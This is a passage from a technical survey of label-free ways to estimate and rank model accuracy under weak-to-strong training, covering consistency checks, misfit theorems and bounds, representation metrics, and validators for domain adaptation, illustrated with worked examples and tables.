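In a test with six classifiers and those seven categories, the new method's estimated error rates were off by about 2.5 percentage points per classifier, compared with 3.8 for the next best method and 4.3 for Platanios and colleagues' 2014 method, which uses only agreement rates. (The paper reports the sum over all six classifiers.) The ranking improved even more. The classifiers' distances from their correct positions added up to 3.7 places for the new method and 11.4 for the 2014 method, compared with an average of 11.7 for a random order. On data without constraints, the new method was only slightly better than the next best method.

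This would help with students whose mistakes contradict each other. But if all the students have learned from the supervisor that a whale is a fish and not a mammal, they will agree with one another and satisfy the constraints.

### Direct answers and sub-questions

A decomposition check compares a model's direct answer to a question with the answer it reaches in steps. *Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked who the female star of *Gone with the Wind* married. The model answered "Clark Gable", her costar. When asked in two steps, it correctly identified the star as Vivien Leigh and then named both her husbands.

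The study applied this check to twelve models on four sets of two-step questions, using sub-questions written by people. For each set, it measured how often a model's two answers matched. Across models, the correlation between this rate and accuracy was between 0.86 and 0.94.

Bottman and colleagues then estimated each model's accuracy from its consistency, using a straight line fitted to the consistency and accuracy of the other eleven models. The estimates were off by 3.0 percentage points on average. The largest error was 13.1 points, on DROP, a set of reading questions that often have numerical answers.

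Estimating accuracy from the agreement between ten sampled answers from the same model gave an average error of 4.6 points, and agreement correlated only weakly with accuracy on two of the four sets. Bottman and colleagues suggest that repeated sampling mostly measures confidence, since a confident model's answers vary little whether or not they are correct. Their check has the advantage of asking the model a different question the second time.

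Fitting the line requires the accuracies of eleven models on the same set of questions, and a user who has the labels to measure those accuracies could score the twelfth model directly. The method would be more useful if a line fitted on one set of questions worked on another, but the study fitted a separate line for each set.

Its models were also ordinary instruction-tuned models, and students trained on weak labels may not follow the same line between consistency and accuracy. In the illustration, 94% of student A's negation pairs and 98% of student B's are consistent. If accuracy among ordinary models is ten points lower than consistency, the line predicts accuracies of 84% for A and 88% for B, but their true accuracies are 80% and 72%. A line fitted to students that copied different amounts from their supervisor could even slope downward.

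Whether these checks expose copied errors depends on what the student has learned. A student that had learned to get the longest questions wrong, as in Burns and colleagues' experiment, might change its answer when the user shortened the question, so a paraphrase check could expose the error. A student might also learn a wrong answer to a two-step question while still knowing the correct answers to both steps from pretraining. A decomposition check could then reveal the copied error, even if every training seed shares it.

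Consistency checks may have an advantage over comparisons between seeds, because the user can choose linked questions that the supervisor never labeled and that change whatever might have misled the supervisor. But if the student has generalized the mistake to the linked questions, or already made it before training, its answers will be consistent even though they are wrong. Researchers could test how often this happens by training several students on the same weak labels and checking whether they follow the line for ordinary models.

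### Searching for consistent labels

Unsupervised elicitation uses consistency to produce answers instead of checking them. The procedure in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, called internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for labels that fit together and then trains the model on them. It gives a set of labels $D$ the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labels}) - I(D).$$

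The first term measures how well the pretrained model predicts each label $y_i$ from its input $x_i$ and the other labeled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to the same math problem. The search usually starts from eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it.

Logical consistency contributes little to this score. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50, so raising a label's predicted probability from 80% to 95% adds 8.6 points, while a contradictory pair subtracts at most 2. Many contradictions remained when the team only maximized the score, so they added a separate step to repair them. Without the consistency requirement, results were only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on preference data the procedure almost always gave every example the same label.

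An older method, contrast-consistent search, relies much more on logic. It trains a probe to give confident, opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Even with its best settings chosen using correct labels, it reached 63% accuracy on TruthfulQA, compared with 91% for ICM. What the pretrained model has learned about which labels belong together evidently matters more than simple logical rules.

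*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that ICM, debate between models and repeated training on a model's own labels all optimize roughly the same quantity, the joint likelihood of the model's behaviors. On this account, these methods favor whatever is most natural to the pretrained model, whether or not it is true. The ICM team showed this with a task designed to be impossible, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

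A false set of labels can therefore score higher than the true set, even if the model has learned which claims are true. Suppose 100 claims are labeled by whether they are true, and the model assigns each label a probability of 80% given the others. When the same claims are labeled by whether a character in the prompt agrees with them, that probability is 95%. If neither set contains contradictions, the sums in the formula are −22.3 for the first set and −5.1 for the second, so the second scores higher.

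Canavan and colleagues built datasets to test for this kind of failure. They took pairs of solutions to math problems, one correct and one incorrect, and changed one at random. In one version a character agreed with the changed solution, in another the changed solution had extra punctuation, and in a third it was written in a different tense. The methods did worst with the features that were most salient to the model. Most methods also sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Instead of ICM, the team used a procedure that takes less compute and that earlier work had found to be about as accurate.

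They also tested training sets in which nearly all answers were the same, and a mix of math solutions and political opinions, where a good method should be less confident about the opinions. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining several predictors, or adding correct labels for easier questions, helped only partly.

The version with the agreeing character resembles weak-to-strong training, where the supervisor's opinion is a salient feature. Burns and colleagues' students copied their supervisor almost perfectly when each question included the supervisor's answer. A search for consistent labels could likewise select the supervisor's opinions, and a consistency check on the resulting student might detect no errors.

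## Estimating the gain from disagreement with the supervisor

Seed agreement, confidence and consistency all favor student B in the illustration, because B copied its supervisor more faithfully. In one family of estimates, made for weak-to-strong training, disagreement with the weak labels can instead be a sign of improvement, because the part of the supervisor's labeling that a student can't reproduce may be mostly errors.

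Misfit measures how far the trained student's answers depart from the weak labels. It is 16% for student A and 4% for student B, so ranking by misfit puts the better student first. This ranking would also favor a student that answered at random, so misfit is useful only under conditions where it indicates improvement.

### The theorem for squared error

Burns and colleagues' experiments had already suggested a link between disagreement and gain. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved one for tasks whose answers are numbers. Let $f$ be the true answers, $g$ the supervisor's and $s$ the student's, and let $\|a-b\|^2$ be the mean squared difference between $a$ and $b$. The theorem has three conditions:

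- The set of functions the student can learn is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. This holds if the student only trains a linear last layer.
- The set contains the truth.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's answers.

The student's error is then at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit:

$$\|s-f\|^2 \le \|g-f\|^2 - \|g-s\|^2.$$

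This follows from treating each way of answering the questions as a point. The functions the student can learn form a convex region, which contains the truth but usually not the supervisor. Training picks the point in the region nearest the supervisor. At that point, the directions to the supervisor and to the truth must be at least a right angle apart, since otherwise a small step toward the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor. The squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

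The algebra follows the same steps. For any $t$ between 0 and 1, the student could have learned $s + t(f-s)$, which can't be closer to $g$ than $s$ is:

$$\|g-s\|^2 \le \|g-s\|^2 - 2t\,\mathbb{E}[(g-s)(f-s)] + t^2\|f-s\|^2.$$

Canceling, dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[(g-s)(f-s)] \le 0$. Therefore

$$\|g-f\|^2 = \|g-s\|^2 + \|s-f\|^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[(g-s)(f-s)] \ge \|g-s\|^2 + \|s-f\|^2.$$

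For example, let $u$ and $v$ be independent coin flips worth $+1$ or $-1$. The truth is $3u$, the supervisor outputs $2u + 2v$, and the student can learn any multiple of $u$. The student's closest fit to the supervisor is $2u$. The supervisor's error is $1 + 4 = 5$, the misfit is 4 and the student's error is 1, so the gain is 4, equal to the misfit. The two are always equal when the region is flat, as it is for an unrestricted linear layer. If the student could only learn $cu$ with $c \geq 2.5$, its closest fit would be $2.5u$. The theorem's upper bound on its error would then be 0.75, but the actual error would be 0.25.

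A user can measure the misfit on unlabeled inputs but doesn't know the supervisor's error, so they can use the theorem to estimate the gain, but not the student's accuracy. The theorem also implies that the supervisor's error is at least as large as the misfit, because the student's error can't be negative.

Charikar and colleagues also cover students that nearly meet the conditions. If the best function the student can learn has an error of $\varepsilon$, the bound loosens by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is small, since $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Training on $n$ weak labels instead of unlimited ones adds terms to the bound that shrink slowly, in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$.

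### Tests of the theorem

In simulations with small networks and 100 synthetic tasks, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. They got similar results with MolBERT, a network pretrained on molecules, which learned from much smaller supervisors to predict properties such as solubility. The gain and misfit also matched in simulations where a nonlinear step after the last layer made the set of functions non-convex.

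They then used the theorem to choose among students of eight supervisors, picking the student with the smallest difference between supervisor error and misfit. The table shows the results in mean squared error.

| Molecular dataset | Supervisor error minus misfit, chosen student | True error, chosen student | Lowest true error of any student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
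| FreeSolv | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 |

The rule picked the best student on two datasets and the fourth best on the other. The second column should be an upper limit on the true error, but it is too low in every row, and two of its values are negative, which is impossible for a squared error. Violating the conditions therefore harmed the ranking less than the error estimates.

This rule needs each supervisor's true error, which a user doesn't have. When all the students share one supervisor, its error is the same for all of them, so the user can rank them by misfit alone. With different supervisors, a large misfit may just mean that the supervisor was inaccurate.

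The sign of the estimate depends on the student being the better model. When Charikar and colleagues had the more capable network supervise the less capable one, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost. The same happened without swapping the networks' roles when they pretrained both on much less data, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one. A user who was wrong about which model had the better features would mistake a loss for a gain of the same size.

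### The extension to cross-entropy

Language models usually train with cross-entropy, not squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to a family of losses that obey a similar triangle rule. For yes-or-no questions, with $f$, $g$ and $s$ now standing for probabilities of yes, the result is

$$\mathrm{CE}(f,s) \le \mathrm{CE}(f,g) - \mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,g) + O(1/\sqrt{k}).$$

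Here $\mathrm{CE}$ is the average cross-entropy, and the misfit is $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,g)$, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student's probabilities to the supervisor's. The extra error term arises because ordinary classifiers don't form a convex set. Averaging the probabilities of two of them usually gives probabilities that no single classifier of that kind could produce. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of $k$ classifiers on top of the strong model. The extra error shrinks as $k$ grows, in proportion to $\sqrt{c/k}$, where $c$ is the number of possible answers.

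The student also has to minimize $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,g)$, whereas standard training on weak labels minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,s)$. Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,g)$ requires soft labels, because it is infinite if the supervisor assigns zero probability to an answer that has positive probability under the student. Training in this direction may be useful in itself, since it led the students in *ErrOPD* to copy far fewer planted errors.

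In a small example, a supervisor gives yes a probability of 8/9 on half of a group of questions and 2/3 on the other half. The student can't tell the two halves apart, so it must give every question the same probability. Training in the direction the theorem requires leads it to give yes a probability of 80%, and the misfit is 0.038.

| Illustration: true share of yes answers | Misfit | Change in cross-entropy from supervisor to student |
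|---|---|---|
| 90% in both halves | 0.038 | −0.038 |
| 8/9 in one half, 2/3 in the other | 0.038 | +0.039 |

In the first row, the supervisor's distinction between the halves was a mistake, and the student improves by dropping it. In the second row, the distinction was correct, so dropping it makes the student worse by about the same amount. The theorem covers only the first row, because in the second the student can't represent the truth. Accuracy doesn't change in either row, since both models answer yes to every question. Mulgund and Pabbaraju state that their result guarantees lower loss, not higher accuracy.

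Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the theorem with GPT-2 supervising three larger versions of itself on four language datasets, and with an old image network, AlexNet, supervising two newer ones. They trained only the top layers of each student. Larger GPT-2 students had more misfit and a lower loss on correct labels, and the image students showed the same pattern. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, which the theorem allows only because of its extra error term. They attribute this largely to the students being unable to represent the truth, because even students trained on correct labels had a noticeable loss. When they measured error against the best strong model's predictions instead of the true labels, gain and misfit matched much more closely.

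That comparison suggests that misfit measures only how much closer the student has moved to the ceiling model. On questions that the supervisor gets right and the ceiling model gets wrong, moving toward the ceiling model makes the student worse. Goel and colleagues found many such questions.

### When disagreement is a bad sign

On yes-or-no questions, a student can only improve on its supervisor where the two disagree. If they disagree on a share $D$ of questions and the student is right on a fraction $r$ of those, then

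$$\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy} = D\,(2r-1).$$

Misfit gives $D$, but the gain also depends on $r$, which a user can't see.

| Illustration, supervisor 70% accurate | Disagreement | Student right where they disagree | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 16% | 81% | 10 |
| Student B | 4% | 75% | 2 |
| A student that answers at random | 50% | 30% | −20 |
| A student that reverses every weak label | 100% | 30% | −40 |

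Ranking the students by misfit puts A above B, but it also puts the random student above both and the worst student first. Treating misfit as the gain would overstate the improvement even for A and B, by 6 and 2 points respectively.

The theorems don't apply to the two bad students because neither fits the weak labels as closely as its model could. The same condition excludes A. If A and B started from the same strong model, B's closer fit shows that A could have fitted the weak labels more closely with more training. The theorems don't compare a model that stopped early with one that didn't, so they don't explain why misfit ranks A and B correctly.

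Other signals, such as agreement between seeds, can rule out the crudest failures. Two seeds of a student that answers at random would disagree on half of all questions, whereas two seeds of A disagree with the weak labels on mostly the same questions. But departures from the weak labels that are consistent across seeds can still be wrong, as they are for a student that reverses every label.

For classification, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a bound in which more disagreement with the weak labels means a higher possible error. Its simplest version is

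$$\text{student error} \le \text{disagreement} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \text{a penalty for unstable answers}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the supervisor's error rate, and $c$ measures how well similar inputs, such as paraphrases, connect correctly labeled examples to mislabeled ones. If $c$ is above 2/3, the middle term is negative. Intuitively, if a student answers similar questions alike and copies a mistake, it will also get the correctly labeled neighbors wrong and disagree with the weak labels there. A student that matches the weak labels closely must therefore have avoided many of the mistakes.

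This doesn't contradict the misfit theorem, because the two results make different assumptions about the student. The misfit theorem assumes the student fits the supervisor as well as it can, so the remaining disagreement shows how much it couldn't copy. Lang and colleagues' bound applies to any sufficiently stable classifier that stays close enough to the weak labels, so extra disagreement might come from poor training.

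Their experiment shows that the amount of disagreement can be misleading. The supervisor was a simple rule that labeled film reviews by whether "incredible" or "horrible" appeared more often. The rule mislabeled 11% of the negative reviews it covered. Across five training runs, students disagreed with it on at most 12% of those reviews, and their error was at most 4%. The rule mislabeled 33% of the positive reviews. Students disagreed with it on up to 29% of them, but the worst student's error was 35%, slightly higher than the rule's.

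### Comparing representations before training

A user might also be able to predict how well a supervisor will teach a given strong model by comparing how the two models represent the inputs. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) proposes a metric that does this without labels.

The metric starts from $n$ unlabeled inputs. For each model, it uses an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ that records how similar the model's internal features are for each pair of inputs, keeping only the features that vary most. From this it computes

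$$P = \tfrac{1}{n}K\left(\tfrac{1}{n}K + \beta I\right)^{-1},$$

where $\beta$ reflects how strongly training is regularized. Applied to any list of labels for the inputs, $P$ keeps the part that a linear layer on those features could learn. If $P_w$ belongs to the supervisor and $P_s$ to the strong model, then $I - P_w$ keeps what the supervisor can't learn, and $P_s(I - P_w)$ keeps the portion of this that the strong model can learn. These are the supervisor's mistakes that the student will copy. Under the paper's assumptions, applying this matrix to the true labels $y$ gives the squared difference between the student and the ceiling model:

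$$\text{gap to the ceiling} \approx \left\| P_s(I-P_w)\,\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\,y \right\|^2.$$

A user doesn't have the labels $y$, so the metric is the operator norm of $P_s(I - P_w)$, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a list of labels. This is the worst case over all possible tasks, and a lower value should mean a better student.

Xue and colleagues give an example in which the student's features contain the answer exactly, while the supervisor's contain it mixed with noise. At one noise level, the supervisor's error is 0.4 and the student's is 0.16, while the bound from the metric is 0.4. The example also shows why misfit should be measured on new inputs, since misfit on the training data could fail to reveal the gain at all. The student fits the weak labels almost perfectly on its training inputs, so its misfit there is close to zero. On new inputs, its misfit is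 0.24, which is exactly its gain.

Xue and colleagues tested the metric in three settings, each with one strong model and many supervisors.

| Task | Strong model | Supervisors | What they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of molecules | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Last layer |
| Moral judgments | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 embedding models, which turn text into vectors | Last layer |
| Science questions, product reviews and reading | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole model |

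They report strong Spearman correlations between the metric and the student's error in all three settings. The metric also tracked the error better than model size did. Some smaller transformers taught better than larger ones, probably because they had trained for longer, and the metric reflected this. Among the language models with smaller activation maps, size correlated poorly with the student's error on Cosmos QA, a reading dataset, but the metric still correlated strongly. The theory assumes that the features stay fixed during training, so it doesn't cover the results for Qwen-7B.

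The strong model is fixed within each setting, so these correlations show that the metric can rank supervisors for one strong model, but not that it can rank students. Students A and B have the same supervisor. If they also started from the same strong model, the metric is identical for both, because it uses features from before weak-to-strong training. It would also be identical for any two questions about the same inputs, even if the supervisor could answer only one of them.

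The theory also assumes that the supervisor was trained on correct labels and makes mistakes only because its features are too limited. A supervisor with good features but wrong beliefs could score well. Finally, the metric has two settings, $\beta$ and the cutoff for which features to keep, and a user without labels can't check which values work best.

### Why unlabeled data can't settle the sign

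Li and Cai, whose work is a new preprint, show what happens to misfit when the student can't represent the truth. For a student that is linear in its training labels, the gain over the supervisor is

$$\|g\|^2 - \|s\|^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f\,(g-s)].$$

Only the last term contains the truth, as in the earlier formula for comparing two students. If the student is the closest fit in a linear set, the first two terms equal the misfit. The last term measures how much of the truth lies in the part of the supervisor's answers that the student left out. If the student can represent the truth, this term is zero and the gain equals the misfit; otherwise, the student may have left out something true.

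The coin-flip example in the opening section shows how large this effect can be. The first supervisor outputs $2u + z + v$, and its student can learn only $2u + z$. The unlabeled data are identical in the two worlds below.

| First supervisor and its student | Truth is $\tfrac12 u + v$ | Truth is $-\tfrac12 u - v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
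| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |

The student drops $v$, which the supervisor had right in the first world and wrong in the second. A rule without trusted labels must predict an improvement with the same probability $p$ in both worlds. It is therefore wrong with probability $p$ in the first and $1-p$ in the second, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Training more students on the same supervisors' labels wouldn't help.

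A user can still reduce the damage from choosing badly by averaging the two supervisors' labels. A student trained on the average has an error of 2.25 in either world, compared with 4.25 for the better of the two original students. The best weighting gives an error of 2, which is 0.25 lower, but it differs between the worlds. Li and Cai prove that without trusted labels, no rule for weighting the supervisors can guarantee an expected shortfall below 0.25.

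### Knowledge and labels that settle it

Outside knowledge can fill in some of what is missing. The table summarizes the cases that Li and Cai analyze.

| What the user knows | What it settles |
|---|---|
| The student can represent the truth exactly | Every student's gain, but not always which student is best |
| A limit on the error of the ceiling model | A range for the gain |
| The exact rule by which each supervisor learned from the truth | Sometimes the gains, sometimes only the ranking, sometimes neither |
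| At least three supervisors, each with errors unrelated to the others' students | The ranking, apart from one unknown number, but not the gains |

The first row doesn't settle the ranking because the students may have different supervisors. The second row is the easiest to use. If the ceiling model's squared error is at most $A$ and the misfit is $M$, the gain lies between $M - 2\sqrt{AM}$ and $M + 2\sqrt{AM}$. In the example, both $A$ and $M$ are 1, so the range is −1 to 3, and the gains in the two worlds are its endpoints. The student is certain to improve on its supervisor only if the misfit is more than four times the ceiling model's squared error. A student that would be nearly perfect with good labels could meet this condition, but a user without correct labels can't measure the ceiling model's error.

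The third row depends on what Li and Cai call leakage. A supervisor trained by a known rule, such as least squares on known features, reveals the part of the truth those features can express and leaves the rest hidden. Unlabeled data determine all the gains only if no student's answers extend into the hidden part, and determine the ranking only if all the students' answers extend into it in the same way. Human supervisors don't follow a known equation, so this case is mainly of theoretical interest. The fourth row requires a form of independence that students with a common background could easily violate. A user can't verify either condition from unlabeled data.

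Trusted labels resolve the problem more directly. The user only needs to estimate $\mathbb{E}[f\,(g-s)]$ by multiplying each trusted answer by the difference between supervisor and student and averaging the products. The number of labels needed to get the sign right grows with the noise and with the inverse square of the gain, so halving the gain quadruples the number. In Li and Cai's simulations, when all the comparisons depended on the same missing information, about 100 to 110 labels kept the chance of any sign error at 10%, whether there were 2 comparisons or 256. When the comparisons were unrelated, the number of labels needed rose from 175 to 749 over the same range.

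Students must be linear in their labels, which rules out most fine-tuning of whole language models and choosing different training settings for each set of weak labels. Early stopping is allowed if the stopping time is fixed in advance. However, the hidden term may then matter even when the student could represent the truth, and ignoring it can give the estimated gain the wrong sign.

The formula for yes-or-no questions needs no such restriction, and it implies that trusted labels are most useful on the questions where student and supervisor disagree. Only these questions affect the gain, and the user can find them without labels. With 20 trusted labels drawn at random from the questions on which A disagrees with its supervisor, the standard error of A's estimated gain would be about 2.8 points, compared with 8.7 points for 20 labels drawn from all the questions. Another 20 labels for B's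 disagreements would give a standard error of 0.8 points. Since the two students have the same supervisor, the difference between their gains is also the difference between their accuracies, which is 8 points with a standard error of about 2.9. The supervisor's own accuracy would remain unknown, and someone would still have to grade the disagreements, which may be among the hardest questions in the set when the student is capable.

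## How well the estimates rank training methods

Misfit ranks student A above student B, but most of the other estimates put B first. This example shows how a ranking can go wrong, but because the students are invented, it doesn't show how often that happens with real training methods. Most of the evidence on that comes from outside weak-to-strong training, mainly from studies of image classifiers adapted to new kinds of data. In those studies, a label-free score often ranks versions of one model reasonably well but fails when comparing models trained with different methods.

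### Rank correlation and selection regret

Spearman's rank correlation compares each model's place by estimated accuracy with its place by true accuracy. If the two places differ by $d_i$ for model $i$, and none of the $n$ models tie, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Selection regret depends only on which model the estimator ranks first. If $a_i$ is the true accuracy of model $i$, and model $k$ has the highest estimate, the regret is $\max_i a_i - a_k$. Estimates that correlate highly with true accuracy can therefore still lead to a bad choice. The table shows how two estimators rank five models.

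| Illustration: true accuracy | 70% | 71% | 72% | 73% | 85% | Spearman | Weighted Spearman | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place given by estimator X | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 12 points |
| Place given by estimator Y | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 points |

X only swaps the two best models, but the model it ranks first is 12 points worse than the best one, which is far ahead of the rest. Y ranks the best model first but puts the other four in reverse order.

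The weighted correlation comes from Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, who wanted a measure that depends more on the models near the top. Let $r_i$ be a model's rank by true accuracy and $\hat r_i$ its rank by the estimate, both counted from the bottom. The model's weight is then

$$w_i = \left(\frac{\max(r_i, \hat r_i)}{n}\right)^2.$$

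This measure replaces each model's rank with a running total of these weights, from the bottom up, and takes the weighted correlation between the two sets of totals. It puts Y above X but still ignores how much accuracy is lost. If the best model were only 74% accurate, X's regret would be 1 point, but both its correlations would not change.

The two correlations can differ greatly on real models. In one of Musgrave and colleagues' tasks, ranking image classifiers by entropy (how uncertain their predictions are) gave a Spearman correlation with accuracy of 0.85 but a weighted Spearman correlation of only 0.25. Classifiers with accuracies from 40% to 70% all had about the same entropy.

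### Test sets, checkpoints and methods

Papers on label-free estimation use "ranking" for three different tasks:

- ranking test sets by how well one model does on them
- ranking checkpoints or settings of one training method
- ranking models that come from different training methods

A good result on one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others. For example, Baek and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.995 for ALine-D, compared with 0.98 for ProjNorm, a score computed by training a reference model on a model's own answers and measuring how far apart the two models are. Both correlations are for a single network, a ResNet18, on images with many kinds and degrees of corruption. The experiment included 29 other networks because ALine-D needs a set of models. The result shows that ALine-D can rank corruptions by how much they reduce this network's accuracy, but not that it can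 pick the better of two networks. Rammouz and colleagues also rank test sets, in their case product categories, for one classifier.

Test sets are easier to rank because an estimator's bias may change little from one to the next. If the estimate for model $i$ is its true accuracy $a_i$ plus a bias $b_i$, the estimator puts a better model $i$ above a worse model $j$ only when

$$a_i - a_j > b_j - b_i.$$

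When two accuracy estimates have the same bias, it cancels in the comparison between them. A network may be about equally overconfident on two similar test sets, but networks from different training methods may be overconfident to very different degrees, so the bias may not cancel when the methods are ranked.

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* and *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking* (2024) both study how to rank models. In the 2024 study, many classifiers train on the same labeled data, and each is scored using only its predicted probabilities on one unlabeled test set. The nuclear norm, which performed best among the scores compared in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, also uses only these probabilities. It is the sum of the singular values of a table of the probabilities, with a row for each input and a column for each possible answer. The sum is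 large when predictions are confident and spread over many answers.

Scores such as the nuclear norm and the average confidence can't detect a model that consistently mistakes one answer for another. On yes-or-no questions, reversing every answer swaps the two columns of the prediction matrix, which leaves both scores unchanged. If a student is certain of everything and says yes $n_1$ times and no $n_0$ times, its nuclear norm is $\sqrt{n_1} + \sqrt{n_0}$, whichever answers are right. The nuclear norm would then distinguish two students trained to near-certainty only by how evenly they divide their answers between yes and no. Classifiers trained on correct labels seldom confuse whole classes, but a weak supervisor may teach a student to do so for some kinds of question.

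### Validators for domain adaptation

The largest tests of ranking without labels come from unsupervised domain adaptation. In this setting, a developer trains models on labeled data from one source, such as scans from one hospital, and unlabeled data from another, called the target. The developer then chooses among the models using a validator, a score that needs no target labels.

Musgrave and colleagues created a million checkpoints by running ten adaptation algorithms with 100 settings each on 31 image tasks, and tested 35 validator versions. Excluding one handwritten-digit task, which they treated as an outlier, models picked using the best validator for each algorithm were on average 1.7 to 6.3 points less accurate than those picked with labels. A developer would probably lose more accuracy, because finding the best validator also requires labels.

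Accuracy on the source data was the best validator for six of the ten algorithms, but it also led to some of the worst choices. On the digit task, DANN reached 92.2% accuracy when the model was chosen using labels, but only 57.6% when it was chosen by source accuracy, the same as before adaptation. On all 12 tasks from another dataset, the models chosen by source accuracy for those six algorithms did no better than the unadapted model. In the cases Musgrave and colleagues plotted, ranking by source accuracy ordered most checkpoints correctly but put the unadapted model first.

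The closest equivalent in weak-to-strong training is accuracy on easy questions with trusted labels. A strong model trained only on such questions may score higher on them than any student that then trained on weak labels, whether or not the weak labels improved accuracy on the hard questions.

Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, tested 13 validators on medical images, using over 80,000 checkpoints trained with ten algorithms. The eleven scenarios included detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and glaucoma in two kinds of eye image. They compared checkpoints from a single algorithm and from all ten together.

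| Validator and scenario | Checkpoints compared | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm, eye images | One algorithm (DALN) | 0.88 |
| Nuclear norm, same eye images | Another algorithm (ATDOC) | −0.42 |
| Error on source data, brain scans | One algorithm (BNM) | 0.57 |
| Error on source data, same brain scans | Ten from each algorithm | −0.04 |

The nuclear norm, which did well in Deng and colleagues' comparison, ranked one algorithm's checkpoints well and another's roughly backward. In the brain-scan example, the correlation disappeared when the team compared checkpoints across algorithms. The last two rows aren't quite comparable, because the pooled set contained only the ten checkpoints from each algorithm that the validator scored highest. These probably differed less in accuracy than a full set, which would by itself lower the correlation. But they are the models a developer would choose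 among, and most other validators had weak or negative correlations in such comparisons too.

On average, the best validator in each scenario picked a model 6.4 points less accurate than the best available one, and the largest gap was 10.6 points. Some of this gap reflects luck, since the highest of many noisy accuracy measurements tends to be an overestimate. The brain-scan measurements were noisy because each test set held only about 100 people.

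Xiong and colleagues also found a real case in which the validator with the higher correlation picked the less accurate model. In one brain-scan scenario, a validator with a correlation of 0.24 picked a model with 81.0% accuracy, while one with a correlation of 0.16 picked a model with 83.2%. The 83.2% figure varied by about 7 points between repetitions, so the order could easily have been reversed.

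Choosing the checkpoint that did best on a few labeled target examples worked about as well as using the best validator. With 25 labeled brain scans, or 5% of the test set in the other scenarios, the chosen checkpoints had an average accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 78.2% for the best validators and 84.5% when choosing with all the labels. With only five scans, or 1% of the test set, the average was 74.8%.

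### Consensus among models

A user can also rank models by how closely each one matches the others. *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested this on outlier detectors, which flag unusual items in a dataset and normally train without labels. The study used seven families of strategies to choose one of 297 detectors for each of 39 datasets.

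None of the published strategies that evaluate each detector separately did significantly better than picking at random. Strategies that use agreement between detectors did better than random. One picks the detector whose rankings are most similar to the other detectors', and another favors detectors that stay stable when their settings change. But these strategies did no better than isolation forest, a standard detector, with randomly chosen settings. Their picks were about as good as the 80th to 110th best of the 297 detectors, and an isolation forest was about as good as the 84th.

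The comparison with a fixed default is worth repeating for weakly supervised models, because a user who already knows that one training method usually works well needs an estimator that beats always using that method. This is a harder test than beating a random choice. Consensus beat random choice among the detectors, but that result is less likely to carry over. The detectors had no common teacher, whereas students trained by one supervisor may resemble each other because they copy it, and the student most similar to the rest may simply be the one that copies it most closely.

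*How Many Validation Labels Do You Need?* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to weak-to-strong training. One of its experiments ranked text classifiers trained with weak supervision, that is, on imperfect labels, often produced by simple rules. The procedure treats the models' vote on each input as the correct label, replaces some of these labels with true ones, and ranks the models by their accuracy on the result. The table gives the selection regret in points. "Chosen" labels are true labels for the inputs on which the vote was least certain.

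| Task | No true labels | 10% chosen | 50% chosen | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 22.3 | 17.6 | 0.2 | 13.5 |
| Film reviews | 14.6 | 11.2 | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| Types of question | 8.5 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| News topics | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Text-message spam | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Without true labels, the regret ranged from half a point to 22 points, and a user could not have known which tasks had high regret. A random half of the true labels should be enough to find a good model without any vote, but the regret in the last column stayed high because the voted answers still made up the other half of the key. A user with a reasonable number of trusted labels may do better to rank students on those labels alone.

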